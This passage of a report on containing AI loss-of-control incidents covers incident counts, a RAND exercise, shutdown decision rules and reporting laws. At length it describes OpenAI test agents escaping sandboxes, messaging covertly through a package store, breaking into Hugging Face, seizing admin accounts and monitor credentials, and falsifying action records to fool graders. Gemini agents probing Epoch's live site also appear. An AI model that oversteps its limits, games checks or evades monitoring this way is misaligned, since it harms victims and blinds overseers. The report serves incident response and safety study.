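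These levels describe AI as a whole, so a firm can face an emergency while the scale stands at 2. A firm needs its own list of indications, with an action for each. For example, the software firm could revoke an agent's keys as soon as the agent opens an outside account, without holding a meeting first. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that future systems may escape control in ways nobody has listed, and that at the highest levels people may have too little time to intervene after detecting a problem.

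### What the incident counts measure

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. According to Hindustan Times, the Observatory counted an average of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, above the earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. It counted more than 300 in July, almost double June's number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

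*Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes the method behind such counts. Researchers use automated tools to collect transcripts that people post publicly, and they merge multiple reports of the same event into one incident. They include an event if there is clear evidence of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended) or of behaviour that resembles scheming or may lead to it. The observatory's figures rely on posts on X.

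Few of these events would count as a loss of control in the sense that people could not stop a system in time, and most of the recorded cases did little damage. In August a personal AI agent in Australia removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to make room for its user. Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the agent apologised but could not put the stranger back.

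The total also depends on somebody noticing an incident, seeing that it matters and writing about it on X, as Eastern Eye (2026) points out. Most of this year's posts came from software developers. The observatory therefore thinks the true number is higher. Incidents seen by staff in a grid control room or an island's customs office would hardly appear in the figures.

The number of posts is roughly the amount of AI use times the rate of misbehaviour times the share of cases that people post. If use and the share posted each grew by 40%, which is plausible in a summer full of news about rogue agents, posts would rise by 96% with no change in the rate of misbehaviour. The observatory also found that the more serious categories made up a larger share of the cases. More use alone would not cause that, although people may post more dramatic stories when the subject is in the news. The observatory's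 data are most useful as a source of examples for a firm's own list of indicators.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Government officials and analysts have practised classifying a loss of control under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times from spring 2025, with 50 players in all. The players acted as the American president's top national security advisers. About a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

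In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their motives.

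If the players blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed AI agents, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, so players in every run asked for faster ways to trace the origin of an AI attack.

Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Responders can take these steps before they have classified the event. In two runs, players disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines.

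The exercise shows how experienced people reason, but not which response would work. RAND chose a scenario that leaned towards loss of control, and the second turn gave the players a definite answer about the cause, which real responders might never get. The worst mistake in a local case could be similar, since a government that blames a foreign rival for what its own AI agents did may cut itself off from the help it needs.

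### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents by how drastic a response they justify:

| Class | Response it justifies | Against an adversarial loss | Against an accidental loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Targeted measures, up to one facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Network shutdowns, closure of cloud regions, action with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks |
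| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

For adversarial losses, each step up the table needs approval from a higher level, and class 2 needs approval from the highest political authority and very strong evidence. Gruetzemacher concedes that such evidence may not arrive quickly. Circuit breakers need no approval in the moment because officials give it in advance when they set the threshold. He considers them generally unsuitable for class 2, where a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. If a breaker fails, he wants disconnection to be the default.

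The software firm falls between classes 0 and 1. It needs the cloud provider's help, but closing some accounts is far less drastic than closing a region. The scheme has no level for private companies acting together, though they could probably end this incident. Gruetzemacher expects an incident that outgrows one data centre to involve many at once, so the firm may have little time to ask for help.

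The regional grid needs circuit breakers, because people cannot approve anything within seconds. Switching off one supplier's agents made the swings worse, so a breaker would work better if it limited how fast every agent can trade or switch equipment. Disconnection would also black out hospitals, so a safer default for a grid is a simple operating mode that does not depend on the agents.

The scheme's scale does not fit the island state. Its single data centre suggests class 0, but switching the platform off would halt essential public services, so for the island this is close to class 2 and needs a decision by its highest authority. Because the platform has cancelled officials' logins, that authority has to work outside it, through signed paper orders and people with physical keys to the data centre.

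### When to act on a doubtful alarm

Whatever the class, somebody has to decide whether the evidence justifies the cost of acting. Let p be the probability that the loss of control is real, D the extra damage from waiting if it is, and C the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when

p × D > C.

Suppose the software firm puts p at 5%, D at $2 billion, including harm to other companies, and C at $50 million for a complete shutdown. Acting saves $100 million on average and costs $50 million, so the firm should act. The break-even probability is C/D, or 2.5%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. For a particular shutdown, 5% may or may not be enough:

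| Case | p × D | C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | $100 million | $50 million | Act |
| Probability of 1% | $20 million | $50 million | Wait |
| Extra damage of $800 million | $40 million | $50 million | Wait |
| Shutdown cost of $150 million | $100 million | $150 million | Wait |
| Probability of 1%, extra damage of $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | Act |

The probability that an alarm reflects a real loss of control depends heavily on how often the alarm sounds falsely. Suppose a real loss of control occurs in one week out of 1,000, and the alarm sounds in 90% of those weeks. If it also sounds in 1% of normal weeks, an alarm means about an 8% chance of a real loss, and the firm should act. If it sounds in 5% of normal weeks, the chance drops to 1.8%, and shutting down is no longer worthwhile.

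Disagreement about the probability alone need not change the decision. If half the firm's experts say 1% and half say 9%, the average is still 5%. Disagreement matters when the experts who give a higher probability also expect more damage. Suppose the first group expects extra damage of $0.5 billion and the second $3.5 billion. The average saving is then ($5 million + $315 million)/2, or $160 million, although the average probability is still 5% and the average damage is still $2 billion.

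The starting example also assumes that the firm must either act now or suffer the whole $2 billion loss. Suppose instead that the firm could find out in an hour whether the loss of control is real, and that a real one would do $200 million of damage in that hour. With a 5% chance that it is real, checking first costs an average of 5% × ($200 million + $50 million), or $12.5 million, against $50 million for an immediate shutdown, so the firm should check. If the agents could do all $2 billion of damage within the hour, checking first would cost an average of $102.5 million, and the firm should shut down at once. Checking first is better if a real loss of control would do less than $950 million of damage in that hour.

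False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate. When the chance of a real loss of control is 5%, nineteen in twenty shutdowns would prove unnecessary, and staff who have sat through several may start to bypass the alarm. Less disruptive partial measures, such as withdrawing the agents' right to open accounts, help because the firm can use them more often.

The person deciding may not bear the damage. If only $400 million of the $2 billion would fall on the firm, it compares $20 million with $50 million and waits. Outsiders who would suffer the other $1.6 billion have good reason to want a warning and, in serious cases, someone else with the power to order a shutdown.

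### Who may order a shutdown, and who must be told

The owner of an AI system can normally switch it off without anyone's permission. Some regulators want to make sure this remains possible. The Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance of June 2026 would have banks and other financial firms keep the ability to override, suspend or deactivate their models, including through a kill switch.

Three sets of rules require AI developers to report serious incidents, or commit them to doing so:

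| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most computationally expensive models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models, to a state office | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
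| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Every deadline starts when the developer discovers or confirms an incident, so a developer that takes three months to notice one can still report on time. The rules therefore do little about slow detection. Even the shortest deadline is too long for a failure like the regional grid's.

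The rules also leave gaps in the three cases. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The software firm uses models but does not develop them, so the law would not require it to report. The EU Code would probably cover the grid if a signatory's model drove the agents, but not if the suppliers had built their own small models.

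SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report incidents, but do not let an official switch off a model in an emergency. Players in the RAND exercise thought the American government had little ability to order targeted shutdowns of vehicles, robots and infrastructure, and would need help from their manufacturers and operators, some of them abroad. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine developers that refuse. That procedure suits a fault that emerges over weeks in a model that customers do not run on their own machines.

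British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by cutting off electricity. A loss of control in the regional grid could meet that test, but one involving the software firm's agents probably would not. Britain has no general law requiring AI developers to report losses of control, and no power designed for restricting an AI service in an emergency. According to Arab48, the observatory has asked the government for a reporting requirement and emergency powers, including temporary limits on some AI services.

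AI companies are also making their own plans. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) relays an Axios report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately preparing for a rogue AI that disrupts banking, telecommunications, power or water. The article compares the exercises to the Pentagon's war games. Because the planning is private, a water company cannot check whether a developer would warn it, and cannot arrange in advance whom to call.

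## Cutting off a single firm: the OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, broke into Hugging Face and took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network. No public incident comes closer to the case of the invented software firm. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, so the record of how the company contained its agents is largely its own.

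The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that each ask for a working attack on a given weakness in a piece of software. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents installed software from an internal package store, which ran on a product called Artifactory, and many agents used the same login. The store therefore linked sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

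### Warnings from May to early July

On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and began to leave their own. On 26 May agents used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and saw instances of forbidden internet access, but the runs continued.

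In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructs the next step from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. According to him, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June. That model could use the same store and benefit from the messages earlier agents had left there, and it later drove most of the intrusion.

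On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights over the store. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to move through the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

Stopping the test run would have cost little, because it served no customers. Suppose a pause would have cost $200,000 in delay and an escape would have done $50 million of damage. Stopping would then have been worthwhile if the chance of an escape was above 0.4%, and the responders had already watched the agents move through the network. OpenAI later wrote that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may explain why nobody treated it as an emergency.

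The agents' traffic overloaded the store late on 4 July. While responders were restoring it the next day, they found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they brought a rebuilt store online with the known weaknesses blocked. The same day, OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw. The cyber tests restarted on 7 July.

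At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet again. Later that day they found a new way to leave each other messages. The clean-up had dealt with the store but left the persistent model in service, and OpenAI had trained that model while the messages and the internet access were available. OpenAI's review found that improvised communication between agents had become more serious during that training. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message exchange existed or why it mattered, so they had no reason to withdraw the model.

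### From the break-in to the discovery

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold in one program to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

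Hugging Face's security team ended the intrusion by cutting the network access, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the victim's report by the Italian technology company noze. That was about 58 hours after the first leak of data from Hugging Face's servers. Several of the firm's security tools had raised signals during the attack, but nobody had connected them in time.

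Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the rest of the repair. The company closed the routes of entry, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, checked that its published software was clean and informed law enforcement. It did this without knowing whose agents had attacked it. In a later summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company wrote that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets connected with security tests.

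On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Its own agents were still running. On 19 July they broke out into OpenAI's research network, and OpenAI's timeline for that day shows what a slow response costs:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual use of the store's accounts |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
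| 15:59 | Agents take control of a machine underneath the store |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55 the next day | Responders delete the new administrator account |

Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. OpenAI has since adopted a rule for alerts from its monitoring of a model's reasoning and actions. It expects the people paged to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule for the alert of 19 July would have stopped the runs about two hours before the agents read the secrets. The sensor credentials matter because an intruder who holds them may be able to interfere with the monitoring that responders rely on for evidence.

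The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders ended six groups of programs (pods) the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. The responders also found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from an outside account the agents had used. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found that outside account and the address of OpenAI's store. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had been responsible.

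### The shutdown of the models

Deleting accounts did not affect the models. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down every workload that used the family of research models behind the intrusion, and it locked down their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another, little-used version from the same family that the search had missed. OpenAI also moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

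The version found on 29 July shows why a firm needs a list of its models before an incident. A large developer saves many versions during training, and staff may copy some for small experiments. If nobody remembers one of these versions, responders cannot lock it down.

Material that the agents left behind caused another failure. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package store uses to sign administrator passes. On 19 July, agents from a different research model, in a separate run, found stored key material and the code for using it in a part of the store that anyone inside could read. They used it to give themselves administrator rights again. OpenAI ties this material to earlier activity in the incident but gives no date. It probably came from the days after the clean-up of 5–6 July, because that clean-up replaced the store. The clean-up therefore left the agents able to return,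 and nobody found the material they left after returning.

The agents in the later run needed no hidden program on the store, because they could use the key to make a new pass whenever they needed one. Locking away only the model that had driven the intrusion would not have stopped them either, because they ran on a different model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra.

### The order of work for any firm

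OpenAI's record suggests six steps that a firm should take once its agents have got out. OpenAI eventually took all of them, but most of them late or twice:

| Step | First response, 5–7 July | Second response, 19–29 July | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the runs | Cyber tests resumed on 7 July | Began to stop ExploitGym on 19 July and blocked it on 20 July | Late, and twice |
| Cut outbound access | Restricted requests through the store | Denied all outbound access at first, then removed the store | Twice |
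| Revoke credentials | Revoked the agents' credentials and withdrew the shared login | Removed 22 administrator accounts and closed the routes to new ones | Twice |
| Lock down weights and derivative models | Left the models in use | Shut them down on 23, 25 and 29 July | Late |
| Rebuild from clean sources | Rebuilt the store | Began to rebuild the whole group of machines, its database and its storage | Twice |
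| Warn outsiders | Told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Early for the supplier, late for the victims |

Responders have to stop the runs first, because agents with administrator rights can create accounts faster than staff can delete them. Next they cut outbound access, which separates the firm from any outside computer or account the agents have been using. They can then revoke credentials without new ones appearing. If they rebuild machines while an old key still works, they may have to rebuild them again.

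Responders should copy anything they plan to delete before deleting it. OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials because it had kept the contents of the outside account. The firm should also send warnings as soon as it sees an outside address or a stranger's login in its logs, even if it does not yet know what happened. An agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed login as early as 13 May, almost ten weeks before OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were involved, and agents used six such logins on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity of 26 May was connected with the July attack, but a warning in May would have told Hugging Face that somebody was misusing those accounts.

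Containment was also easier than it might be elsewhere because, in the published accounts, the models ran only on OpenAI's own systems, and the agents used outside machines only as relays and storage. Ending the runs therefore ended the activity everywhere. The hypothetical software firm's agents start new copies on rented machines, so the firm would need the cloud provider's help before the first step could work.

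Restarting needs as much care as stopping. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, a day after rebuilding the store, without withdrawing the model or asking why agents had been leaving messages. After 20 July it assessed each kind of work separately before letting that work resume, with limits on network access and closer monitoring.

### If the firm cannot or will not act

Hugging Face could cut off the intruding agents without OpenAI's permission. A victim can close its own side of a connection and replace its own credentials, which in this case was enough to stop the damage to Hugging Face. But it could not stop the runs, so the agents could still target someone else.

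Victims also need tools that work during an attack. Hugging Face first tried using commercial AI models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and now advises other defenders to have such a model ready beforehand.

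Cloud and network companies could have done more if they had known what to look for. The agents staged the attack from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and they stored data in an account at another service. Forlini reported that OpenAI had confirmed its models broke into accounts at four public services. Each of those services could have closed the account without asking OpenAI. Modal's own platform remained secure, so the company may have seen nothing unusual beyond one customer's activity.

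The agents also relied on ordinary public services for much of their communication, and noze notes that such traffic rarely sets off alarms. Providers would therefore depend on a warning from the firm or a victim. The most useful warning would include addresses, account names and a way to recognise stolen credentials without publishing them. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, comparing these details could have revealed the connection three days earlier.

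If the firm refused to act, its cloud provider would have the most direct power over it. Cloud contracts commonly allow a provider to suspend a customer whose use endangers others. The provider could start by cutting outbound connections, which would let the firm's staff keep working inside its systems. If a developer owns its data centres, outsiders would have to turn instead to the companies that supply its network connections or, in the extreme case, its electricity. Those suppliers would probably want a court order first.

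Courts have helped with similar problems before. In October 2020 an American court let Microsoft have hosting companies disable the servers behind Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers, and Microsoft kept taking down the replacements the operators set up. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete intruders' software from hundreds of private mail servers whose owners had not removed it. Both cases took preparation, whereas the agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face. A court order is therefore better suited to a firm that keeps refusing to act than to the first day of an emergency.

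Regulators and prosecutors became involved after the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported in late August that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents, steps that secure evidence but do not stop a system.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier asked why the US government was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the case with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread through the early internet in 1988. Its author was convicted, and an appeals court held that prosecutors only had to prove that he meant to gain access without permission, not that he meant to do damage. The case against OpenAI is weaker because nobody has shown that any employee intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. A conviction would punish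 a loss of control after it happened, but the prospect of one might make firms stop suspicious runs sooner.

### What outsiders have verified

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

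Their work covers the behaviour of the agents, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It excludes the earlier training incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI's investigation and repairs. No independent team has therefore publicly confirmed the containment record from 19 July onwards. Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents.

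Within their scope, the investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their results look legitimate. The common account, which Hugging Face shared, was that the agents had come to steal the test's answers, but they could already produce those. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their actions. They developed a way to falsify those records, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

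This affects containment because responders depend on the same records. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The volume of data was also an obstacle. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reported that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of it, and that the agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong.

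A commenter on LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter proposed a law forcing companies to accept investigators once an incident passes a set severity, with access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

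### Detection lags compared

Detection lag is the time between the first unauthorised action and the moment when the responsible people recognise it. For OpenAI the lag is nine days if it starts with the first leak from Hugging Face on 11 July, and 55 days if it starts with the unauthorised internet access of 26 May. Other organisations have had breaches too, though the public details are much thinner:

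| Incident | Detection lag | Who noticed | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | 9 to 55 days, depending on the starting point | Hugging Face saw the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | 41 production servers, four private code repositories, accounts at four services |
| OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal, disclosed in September | Unclear | Unclear | Non-public files read, files written to an internal government server |
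| Anthropic's tests, from April | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic, when it reviewed old test runs | Three organisations, and a malicious package on fifteen computers |
| Meta's test, disclosed in August | Unclear | Meta disclosed it | At least one outside organisation |
| Google's Gemini agents in a test by Trajectory Labs, October | Noticed while the agents were active | Epoch AI, whose website they were probing | About 40 agents, more than 36,000 requests |
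| The UK AI Security Institute's tests, July | Noticed during the tests | The institute's own staff | Machines isolated within an hour |

The institute's hour is the time its staff took to react after they noticed something, which is separate from the detection lag. By the same measure, OpenAI took five and a half hours on 19 July, and on 27 June it noticed but did not stop the run. Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that even the institute's agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs in one study. Quick isolation limits what such an action can lead to but does not prevent the action itself.

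Anthropic took a long time to find its incidents because nothing had forced anyone to look before the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the company's disclosure on 31 July. According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, in some of these test incidents the model did not have to break out, because a configuration error had left the internet open while the model's instructions described a simulation. Such an escape sets off no alarm about a broken barrier, but firms can find it by checking every outbound connection against a list of permitted addresses.

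The Australian case is more serious in one respect, because the agent reached a government's systems. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* described the target as a national healthcare database, which the agent entered while doing research. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reported that the agent wrote files to an internal server, and that Australia was still doing a forensic investigation at the end of September. Written files make recovery harder because the owner has to find out what they are and whether anything has used them.

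Public disclosure usually comes much later than in the Hugging Face case. Manifold Security, a company that protects AI systems, collected 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

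OpenAI's announcement of 21 July came 10 days after the first leak from Hugging Face, but 70 days after the first message in the package store. Companies that count from a later event will appear to have disclosed faster. The ledger also omits unreported incidents, and ITPro mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches. If so, the published cases are a small sample, and probably the more visible ones.

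### Incidents disclosed in October and November

The Trajectory Labs incident began on 20 October. In November, andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* relayed the details from the security site BleepingComputer. Trajectory Labs, a research company, wanted to see how agents behave when their task has no solution. It told them to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly instructed them never to give up. The problems supposedly came from a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, so about 40 agents began to probe Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and internal records.

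Epoch noticed and set up a message line for the agents to write to its staff and a test address where it could watch them. In three hours it recorded 36,411 requests to the test address, 487 messages and more than 200 attempts to open the benchmark's records. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently.

Trajectory Labs repeated OpenAI's mistake on a smaller scale by leaving the agents running with some network routes open while it tried to contain them. It moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, but some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real one. When the company blocked direct access, the agents tried other network routes and outside services. Ending the runs and denying all outbound access would have been simpler, and no customers depended on the experiment.

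In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the American aviation regulator. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said an unnamed contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence could be responsible, although he also said he was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigators instead linked the aviation outage to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity.

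Nobody has published evidence that AI agents caused any of them. After a summer of real incidents, people will suspect AI sooner, so they are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

### Did OpenAI lose control?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks OpenAI lost control of part of its own infrastructure. The events of 19 July support him. For several hours, agents held administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud systems, read its stored secrets, and created accounts and network connections that nobody had approved. During the attack on Hugging Face, the people responsible could not have stopped the agents in time because they did not know what was happening. Under the definition used here, this was a localized loss of control.

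The opposing view is that these were specification and security failures, with no rogue agent involved. OpenAI had given its agents tasks that may have no solution. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI had also trained the main model to persist, sometimes rewarded it for getting around obstacles, and switched off the safeguards that its products use. OpenAI later found in tests that the tendency to break into infrastructure could be more than a hundred times lower under the settings of its public products.

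The security failures were also ordinary. The agents shared one login, and an old configuration error gave a single account at Hugging Face far more rights than it needed. Writing in TechRadar, a threat-hunting specialist argues that the incident should not count solely as a failure of AI, since instructions cannot make up for weak infrastructure. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the agents made a potentially destructive request to a cloud service, they had it simulated instead of carried out.

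The weakness of this view is that the agents often recognised the limits and went past them. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents noted that attacking an outside company was beyond their task but continued, partly because others were already doing so. Of roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered telling OpenAI, and none did. Researchers told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot.

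The disagreement is partly about words. "Rogue" suggests a system with its own aims that resists its owner, and there is little evidence of that here. OpenAI found little sign that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders, and its staff regained control within about a day of moving to end the runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss of control as one where recovery is extremely costly or impossible, so this incident does not qualify. The known damage is also far below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues place a bounded loss of control.

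What the agents could reach matters more to responders than what they were trying to do. A firm that accepts the security explanation may fix the flaw, restart and consider the matter closed, as OpenAI did on 7 July. A firm that accepts Russell's reading would also replace every secret the agents could have read, rebuild the machines they controlled, and distrust the monitoring tools whose credentials they held. The signing key supports the stricter course because another model's agents found it and used it to regain administrator rights, although nobody has shown that any agent left it there to survive a clean-up.

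## Isolating a power grid or other infrastructure sector

OpenAI's responders could stop the test runs because no customers depended on them. But if a grid operator or a water company stops its systems, people may die. So to isolate an infrastructure sector, operators have to keep the service going while they cut the connections through which a loss of control could spread.

These companies run office systems, which handle email, billing and planning, and operational technology, which runs physical equipment such as pumps, valves and high-voltage switches. Operators can protect operational technology with an air gap or with segmentation, which divides a network into zones with few, guarded connections. Grid operators can also island part of a grid by disconnecting the power lines around it and letting it balance its own supply and demand.

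Segmentation and air gaps block data, while islanding cuts the flow of electricity between a grid and its neighbours. Responders may need one without the other, because an outside AI system's instructions arrive over the data network, but emergency power from neighbouring regions arrives over the power lines.

### Zones, conduits and one-way links

The usual reference for segmentation is IEC 62443, an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. It defines a zone as a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit as a group of communication channels that connect zones. The designer lists every conduit, decides what traffic it may carry and blocks everything else. In a water company, the pumps and their controllers might form one zone, the emergency shutdown equipment another and the billing computers a third.

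The standards grade protection from level 1, against casual or accidental misuse, to level 4, against skilled attackers with extensive resources. At level 3 and above, operators must be able to block all traffic across a zone's boundary on demand, and traffic must be blocked automatically if the device protecting the boundary fails.

The strength of a boundary depends on who can change it. Many companies separate their networks only by settings in shared equipment, which an AI system with administrator rights over that equipment could change. *CI Fortify* (2026), cyber security guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with foreign partners, calls such controls minimally effective and accepts them only as an interim measure. The agency wants operators to manage vital networks from dedicated machines that nobody can reach from less trusted networks.

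A one-way link, or data diode, is typically an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back, whatever the settings. A plant can use one to send its temperature and pressure readings to an outside AI model. The model can then predict that a pump will fail, but it cannot switch the pump off.

Many programs expect a reply to each message, so a badly installed diode can disrupt the plant. A diode also doesn't stop staff from reading the outside model's advice and carrying it out. If they follow every recommendation without checking it, the model controls the plant through them.

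### Colonial Pipeline and hidden dependencies

Segmentation works as containment only if the protected side can operate alone. On 7 May 2021 criminals attacked the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) says the shutdown closed 8,850 km of pipeline and caused a week of fuel shortages.

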